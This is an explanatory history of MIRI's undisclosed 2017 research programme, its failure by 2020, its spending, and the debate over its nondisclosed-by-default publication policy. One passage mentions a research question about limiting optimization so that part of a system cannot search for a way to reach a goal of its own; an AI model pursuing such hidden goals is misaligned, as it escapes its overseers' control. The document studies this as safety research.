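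Soares also cited the debate about AI risk as an example. He wrote that serious people in 1998 said things like "we could just unplug it", and that concern spread among scientists only after its main proponents had clarified their own thinking. By 2018, he argued, a 14-year-old could avoid that confusion by reading *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Clearer arguments probably helped, but machine learning also improved enormously in those years, which would have made scientists take powerful AI more seriously in any case.

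### What MIRI was trying to build

The new programme was partly an attempt to make MIRI's ideas easier to test. Its researchers would build software to try out their intuitions, along with infrastructure to let them do so quickly. The programme grew out of separate ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had begun a forerunner around 2015. MIRI did not release the technical content. Soares made public only three themes and some remarks on how the work was going.

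The most ambitious theme was finding a replacement for gradient descent, the method behind modern machine learning. A neural network starts with random numbers as its settings. The computer works out which small change to each number would reduce the network's errors on some examples, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. The finished network may work very well, but nobody chose its settings or can simply read off what they do. MIRI wanted a foundation for optimization that would apply just as broadly, but that its designers had made transparent and alignable from the beginning. It didn't have to match machine learning in speed or convenience. Soares said it would not be sorting cat pictures anytime soon, and he admitted that many ways of attempting this were "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed".

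MIRI also hoped to find parts of cognition that could be "very transparent as cognition", meaning roughly that a person could follow the thinking by looking at the mechanism. Traditional symbolic AI offers something like this, since programmers write its rules by hand. Soares wanted to find such parts without returning to that approach or ignoring the less explicit processing that neural networks do.

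The remaining theme was experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had previously put into a computational environment. Soares didn't describe the experiments, but he gave an example of a question the programme might clarify, which was whether there is a loophole-free way to put an upper limit on how much optimization happens inside an optimizer. With such a limit, a developer might be able to rule out that part of a system was searching hard for a way to reach a goal of its own.

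MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematically minded programmers. Every expression in Haskell has a type, such as "number" or "list of numbers", and the compiler rejects a program whose types don't fit together. MIRI's researchers often used type theory, the mathematics behind this, to think about their code. They wanted abstractions that would let them reason coherently about whatever they built. In 2018 MIRI hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, who was working on languages that would be efficient and allow strong formal guarantees about how they behave. Soares considered that goal very ambitious.

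Although the programme involved a lot of engineering, Soares saw it as a new angle on MIRI's old problems, and warned that people who weren't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by this either. He said that while working on the new ideas, he had solved the original version of an agent foundations problem about how an agent can trust its successors. This was the one result he reported that outsiders could have assessed. He promised a paper on it "soon. Or, at least, eventually", but it was still forthcoming when MIRI published its review of 2018.

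### Why replace gradient descent if time was short?

This programme was in tension with MIRI's timelines. MIRI thought that an early AGI would probably resemble the machine learning systems of the day, yet the programme it began in 2017 sought an alternative to the method that produced those systems.

MIRI already had an agenda that fitted the forecast better, its machine learning agenda of 2016. A participant in the discussion of *MIRI update and fundraising case* explained that this agenda assumed a fairly pessimistic scenario, in which there might be little time left and AGI might not be much more principled than deep learning. But MIRI's researchers moved away from it around the time their timelines were getting shorter.

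Soares answered that even great progress on robustness would leave an AGI built on principles like today's "too opaque to align in practice". If he is right, the tension largely goes away, because an AGI that resembles current systems is what MIRI was trying to prevent. Shorter timelines then make an alternative more urgent, though they also leave less time to find one. MIRI also still thought AGI was quite likely to take longer to arrive.

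Soares was less categorical elsewhere in the same post. He acknowledged that the easiest way to build an alignable AGI might also involve descendants of deep learning. If deep learning was already very close to AGI, he wrote, MIRI's research would matter mainly where it applied directly to deep learning systems. A replacement for gradient descent would be of little use in that case, though some of the understanding gained in developing it might still apply.

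MIRI's position was consistent, but it depended heavily on the claim about opacity, which Soares offered as MIRI's "sense" of the matter. Someone who thought researchers could learn to see inside trained networks, or could align them without doing so, had good reason to prefer work on existing systems. Even if MIRI was right, AGI developers would have had to give up a method that was working very well for one that was slower or harder to use, because MIRI's new method was not meant to compete with machine learning on efficiency. MIRI needed enough time to discover the method, make it work at a large scale and persuade others to adopt it.

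### Hiring and spending

Soares said that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its work only by hiring a rather unusual kind of mathematician, but that the new programme could also use excellent engineers. In December 2017, MIRI set a goal of hiring about ten new research staff in two years, most of them software engineers. Three joined in 2018. By December 2019 MIRI had added eight, and a ninth was due to start in February 2020, which would bring the research team to 20.

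MIRI recruited many people through all-expenses-paid workshops that introduced programmers and computer scientists to AI risk. It ran eight in 2018. One participant from that year joined the staff full-time, four became interns, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year.

Spending rose even faster than staff numbers:

| Year | MIRI's total spending |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.65 million |
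| 2016 | $1.75 million |
| 2017 | about $2.1 million |
| 2018 | just over $3.75 million |
| 2019 | about $6 million |
| 2020 | slightly above $7.4 million |

Salaries accounted for most of this. In 2018 MIRI also spent about $300,000 on securing and renovating a larger office and $170,000 on interns, and in 2020 it paid to relocate staff because of COVID-19. Donors funded the growth even though they could see little of the main research. A boom in cryptocurrency prices had brought MIRI large donations at the end of 2017, and Open Philanthropy gave $4.38 million in 2020 alone, according to MIRI.

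MIRI spent about $17 million from 2018 to 2020. The 2017 programme was its largest focus in those years, but the total also covers agent foundations, workshops and administration, so the programme itself cost less.

### "Steady progress", then failure

In its 2018 review, MIRI called progress on the new directions "steady and significant" and in line with its high expectations, though significantly slower than it would have liked. It attributed part of the delay to the usual difficulties of developing software.

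In December 2019 Soares again reported "steady progress", though slower than he had expected. By progress he meant feeling less confused each week than the week before. The researchers would stare at a difficulty for hours and then realise they had been thinking about it wrongly, or they would notice that order theory, the mathematics of rankings and hierarchies, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He hoped that enough of this would lead to exciting results on the core problems of alignment, and expected some reasonably soon. But he was disappointed by how much time had so far gone into clearing up his own confusions.

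A year later MIRI announced that its leaders were giving up on the programme as their main effort. Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing on it. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed.

If MIRI made mistakes in carrying out the work, another team might succeed with the same ideas, but if the theory was wrong, nobody should try. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the technical content, and Soares couldn't tell even with it. The reversal also shows that the feeling of deconfusion was an unreliable measure of progress. Soares had felt his confusion lifting week by week in 2019, but this didn't lead to the results he expected.

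MIRI stopped the projects partly because they were moving too slowly. Soares believed that alignment researchers were working to a deadline, and that a slow project was worth abandoning for one with a real chance of shaping the first AGI systems. The projects had failed in that sense, but MIRI had not shown that the approach was impossible. Many at MIRI, including Soares, kept some hope in the theory and thought that someone might still rescue the projects by finding out what had gone wrong. But attempting this would have taken time from the search for something better.

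Some staff left MIRI because it was moving away from the work that suited them, while others tried to save the 2017 research or turned to new experiments. Many of the researchers had spent the year living and working together in the countryside because of the pandemic. MIRI thought this had shortened its feedback cycles and helped it change course faster, and it counted dropping the programme as the biggest such change.

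After the failure, MIRI's leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most alignment proposals and didn't expect their next direction to look much like the ones popular elsewhere. Their pessimism was partly reasonable, since the failure of one alternative to gradient descent doesn't make neural networks easier to understand. But they had just misjudged the research they knew best, which was also a reason to be less sure of their judgments about other people's research.

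MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 regrouping and found no new approach it was willing to commit to. In January 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research, because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and the public and policymakers had been more receptive than it expected. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares, who was now MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) calls for a global halt to frontier AI development. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left.

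## Keeping research nondisclosed by default

Outsiders know only the outline of the 2017 programme because MIRI chose to keep the rest private. In April 2017 MIRI announced that it would keep its exploratory work private at least through late 2017 and consider in the autumn whether to make any of it public. MIRI wasn't sure whether the work would also help people build AGI, and even a small speed-up would leave less time for alignment research. Researchers would also not have to think through the risks of each new result if the work stayed private.

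A donor who publishes yearly comparisons of AI safety charities recalled that MIRI had already declined to publish something in 2010 for similar reasons. Salamon wrote that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, although the paper contained no practical engineering.

On 22 November 2018 MIRI adopted a policy that Soares called "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results discovered at MIRI would stay internal "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", usually based on a specific safety benefit MIRI expected from the release. MIRI continued to publish some agent foundations work. The policy went further than the donor had expected. A year earlier, the donor had understood that MIRI would do secret research largely in addition to its existing programmes.

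Accounts differ on how hard it was to release a result. Soares described closed research retreats where everyone knew that ideas would leave the room only after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process", if at all. A defender of the policy said that if everyone involved in a project thought it should obviously be public, they could publish it without much bureaucracy, because the policy was meant to stop people from feeling pushed into a decision too early.

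That pressure helps explain why MIRI made nondisclosure the default instead of just allowing researchers to withhold their work. Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in 2017 and published in 2022, grades how well an AGI project keeps its ideas secret. A project gets the grade "token" if everyone accepts that some ideas are secret and nobody is supposed to push to publish discoveries that would obviously advance capabilities, but in practice a colleague always objects to the secrecy.

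### The case for withholding results

Soares said he was explaining how he thought about the decision, not giving an argument that would persuade any rational person. His reasoning starts from the possibility that an insight into alignment would also help people build more powerful AI. He used two older pieces of mathematics to show how differently this could turn out.

The first is interval arithmetic. Computers normally store a number with a limited number of digits, so calculations pick up small rounding errors that the user can't see. Interval arithmetic instead gives each number a lower and an upper bound. Given a number between 4 and 9, it returns a square root between 2 and 3. The user learns how large the error could be, but the calculation is no faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, it should share them as widely as possible, because they would make AI safer without making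 it more capable.

Probability theory was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and they still use it to understand their algorithms. This is true even though a programmer can build a system that recognises cats in photographs without thinking much about probability. If MIRI found something comparable, publishing it might bring dangerous AI closer.

Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI had, since it might take five or ten years to see what other ideas followed from it. He concluded that MIRI should be cautious about releasing results and perhaps delay them for a very long time.

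A researcher who later worked with Soares on a private project described how this worry could count against even a promising idea. The team feared that it had a low chance of a big success, while sharing its ideas might carry, say, a 15% chance of a big boost to capabilities whether or not the project succeeded. If the chance of success is 1%, sharing is worth it only if success would do more than 15 times as much good as the boost would do harm (0.15 ÷ 0.01). If the chance is 10%, the threshold falls to 1.5 times. The researcher stressed that the numbers were very rough and that a 10% chance is hard to tell from a 1% chance in work like this. The calculation therefore illustrates a possible case for secrecy but doesn't establish that secrecy was right for MIRI.

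Soares also conceded that the worry mattered less if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, because MIRI's ideas would then probably have no time to influence capabilities research. His own example supports this, since it took centuries to get from probability theory to programs that recognise cats. This weakened the case for secrecy at an organisation whose senior staff had recently shortened their timelines. Soares answered that MIRI's researchers still disagreed a good deal about timelines, and that he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. His answer is reasonable, since in 2017 they had thought it quite likely that AGI would not exist by 2035.

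Short timelines also make long delays more harmful. MIRI could publish a withheld result later but could not take it back once published, which is a good reason to wait if there will still be time to use the result. But a 2018 result withheld for ten years would first reach other researchers in 2028, and would be of little use to them if AGI had already arrived. Soares acknowledged that delay leaves others less time to build on a result and makes them more likely to waste effort rediscovering it.

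### Thinking without an audience

Much of Soares's argument was that the policy would speed up research, which matters more if time is short. He said that he and other MIRI researchers had noticed themselves reflexively avoiding ideas whose effect on capabilities they hadn't yet considered. If they limited themselves to ideas that were clearly safe to share, they would have to ignore many that were only probably safe, and he suspected that most of the deep insights were among those. Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely at closed retreats. Under the new policy, they could discuss an idea with colleagues first and assess its dangers only when someone wanted to release it.

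One MIRI-funded researcher whom the policy didn't directly affect instead published the vast majority of their work and didn't pursue a line of inquiry that seemed likely to increase risk. Soares would probably have replied that this was the self-censorship he was trying to avoid. They disagreed about whether alignment researchers can make enough progress without going near dangerous ideas. MIRI's evidence on this was its own researchers' reports, which show that they felt freer but don't show that they discovered more.

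Soares also thought that explaining unfinished work took a lot of time and helped few people. He often met readers of MIRI's papers who had deeply misunderstood why MIRI did the research. He preferred to wait to explain the ideas until they were clearer, though he might share them earlier with a project that was committed to the common good, took security seriously and wanted this kind of research.

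Only 19 months before, in April 2017, MIRI had been more positive about writing up results. It said that the benefits of the papers and of the writing itself would often outweigh the time it took researchers. In 2018, Soares still said that writing the logical induction paper had made its authors less confused. Reducing confusion was the purpose of the new programme, so MIRI may have been giving up a useful research method along with the publicity.

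### What MIRI expected to lose

Soares listed the costs himself and expected them to be substantial:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract researchers and to judge them, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- It would do less to speed up the work of researchers elsewhere.
- It would get less scientific feedback from visitors and outside researchers.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
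- Keeping secrets would itself take effort and cause social friction.

Soares planned to work hard on recruitment and wasn't very worried about the loss to outside researchers. He thought MIRI would probably have to accept the other three drawbacks in full. Those drawbacks were why it hadn't adopted the policy years earlier, when it needed money more and thought of outreach as one of its strengths. By then many other people were doing outreach, and he expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research significantly overall.

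The difficulty with recruitment was manageable, at least in numbers, since MIRI kept adding research staff in 2019. The loss of feedback was potentially more serious, because even MIRI's own researchers had trouble measuring the programme's progress.

### Reactions outside MIRI

A week later, the news site Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that MIRI was the first prominent AI research organisation to stop openly publishing all of its findings, in a field where researchers routinely posted papers online before peer review. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told Axios that MIRI's step was useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences. MIRI's case was hard to learn from, though, because outsiders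 couldn't see what it had withheld and so couldn't tell whether publishing it would have done any harm.

Commenters on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018) were fairly sympathetic to the policy. One called it very bad for outreach and for building the field, but sensible for an organisation that cared only about research progress. Another saw the same problem in biosecurity, where talking openly about how to prevent an attack could give someone the idea for it. This commenter agreed that it is a real drawback to have to separate what one thinks about from what one discusses.

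The objections came mostly from people who hoped to work on the same problems. One reader, who was planning a dissertation on how to limit an AI system's impact, said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had, but still thought the policy might be beneficial. Another pointed out that MIRI's future researchers were probably learning the subject from its existing work, and suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it understood an area well enough to know they were safe. Dedicated students, this reader said, would read even scraps. Posting notes would have addressed Soares's complaint about the time it takes to write papers, but MIRI would still have had to decide which notes were safe.

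Nondisclosure made it hard for donors to judge MIRI's work. One donor who compared charities each year accepted that some safety research might have to be secret, and didn't want researchers to reveal dangerous ideas to raise money. But outsiders couldn't tell whether a charity published nothing because its ideas were dangerous, because it had found nothing, or because its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets. After giving to MIRI for many years, the donor decided not to in 2018 and again in 2019, mainly because of the lack of disclosure, though MIRI's large budget was also a factor.

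The donor suggested that large funders could read the secret work and tell smaller ones whether it was worth supporting. As far as the donor knew, MIRI had no such arrangement.

MIRI did not run short of money. According to the donor's figures, it had reserves for about a year and a half at the end of 2018. Two years later it had $13.38 million and planned to spend $6.5 million in the coming year, so its reserves would last about two years. So although MIRI lost at least one regular donor over the policy, others more than made up the difference, and it was under little financial pressure to disclose its research.

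The donor raised a further concern in 2019, after academic philosophers published two critiques of functional decision theory. The donor thought the critiques were mostly mistaken but showed convincingly that MIRI's researchers misunderstood some of the academic work they were arguing against. MIRI's secrecy had probably worsened its isolation from academic philosophy. MIRI responded that a leading philosophy journal had recently accepted one of its decision theory papers.

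### Secrecy between colleagues

Jessica Taylor, who had written up MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda, left in 2017, before MIRI adopted the general policy. In 2021 she criticised a rule from her time there that researchers shouldn't ask each other what they were working on. She argued that the rule hid only who was working on a secret project, and that nobody could learn anything useful about AI from knowing that. MIRI could instead have let people say that they had a secret project without saying which one. This seemed to her so clearly better that she suspected the rule served other purposes, such as isolating and controlling people, even if nobody had designed it to.

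Others replied that strict secrecy is normal in some organisations, such as intelligence agencies, which often don't let people say they work there. One argued that an organisation should set up its rules before it has a dangerous secret, because afterwards may be too late. Another had the impression that many MIRI researchers found it easier to say nothing than to keep track of what they were allowed to say. Taylor answered that the rule was compulsory, so the researchers' preferences couldn't explain it.

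These replies make her suspicion about motives look weaker, since cautious people often adopt rules that are too broad. But nobody explained why her narrower rule wouldn't have worked. Her account also matters for the 2018 policy. Soares expected researchers to benefit from talking freely with one another before they had to worry about the outside world, and they would lose much of that benefit if they couldn't ask what a colleague was doing.

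Soares wrote that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them but had misunderstood some of their conversations. He gave an example about his ideas for how people might use an early AGI. He did not discuss the rule about asking colleagues.

Abram Demski, the co-author of "Embedded Agency", stayed much longer and came to doubt that secrecy helped. MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024. That August, he wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) that secretive research lacks the feedback that public research gets. His impression was that this slows it down significantly, "contrary to some views at MIRI". He also found it hard to see how secret work would ever do any good. People at MIRI had assumed that something would happen if they had a good enough idea, but it was never clear to him what that would be.

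Demski still thought some research should be private, roughly the kind that would produce dangerous capabilities. He planned to write more in public himself and to let outsiders join more of his research calls. His judgement carries some weight because he had done both private and public research, though he could not know how fast a private project would have gone in public. Soares's prediction that secrecy would speed up research had the same weakness.

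### Publishing more of its thinking

By then MIRI had begun to explain itself more openly. It had kept *Six Dimensions* internal for more than four years before releasing it. In January 2024 MIRI turned to policy and public communication, having lost hope of a technical solution in time, and this removed much of the reason for its earlier silence. In 2018 Soares had wanted MIRI to leave persuasion to others so that it could concentrate on solving the problem, but persuasion was now the main way it hoped to help.

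MIRI has been more open about its views on the danger of AI than about the research it withheld. A member of its communications team acknowledged that MIRI had not explained its research well in the past, partly because it was deliberately keeping the work secret, and said that improving this was not the highest priority. When MIRI later sought money from the public, one reader asked for a list of what it had produced in recent years and what each project had cost, omitting only details too dangerous to describe.
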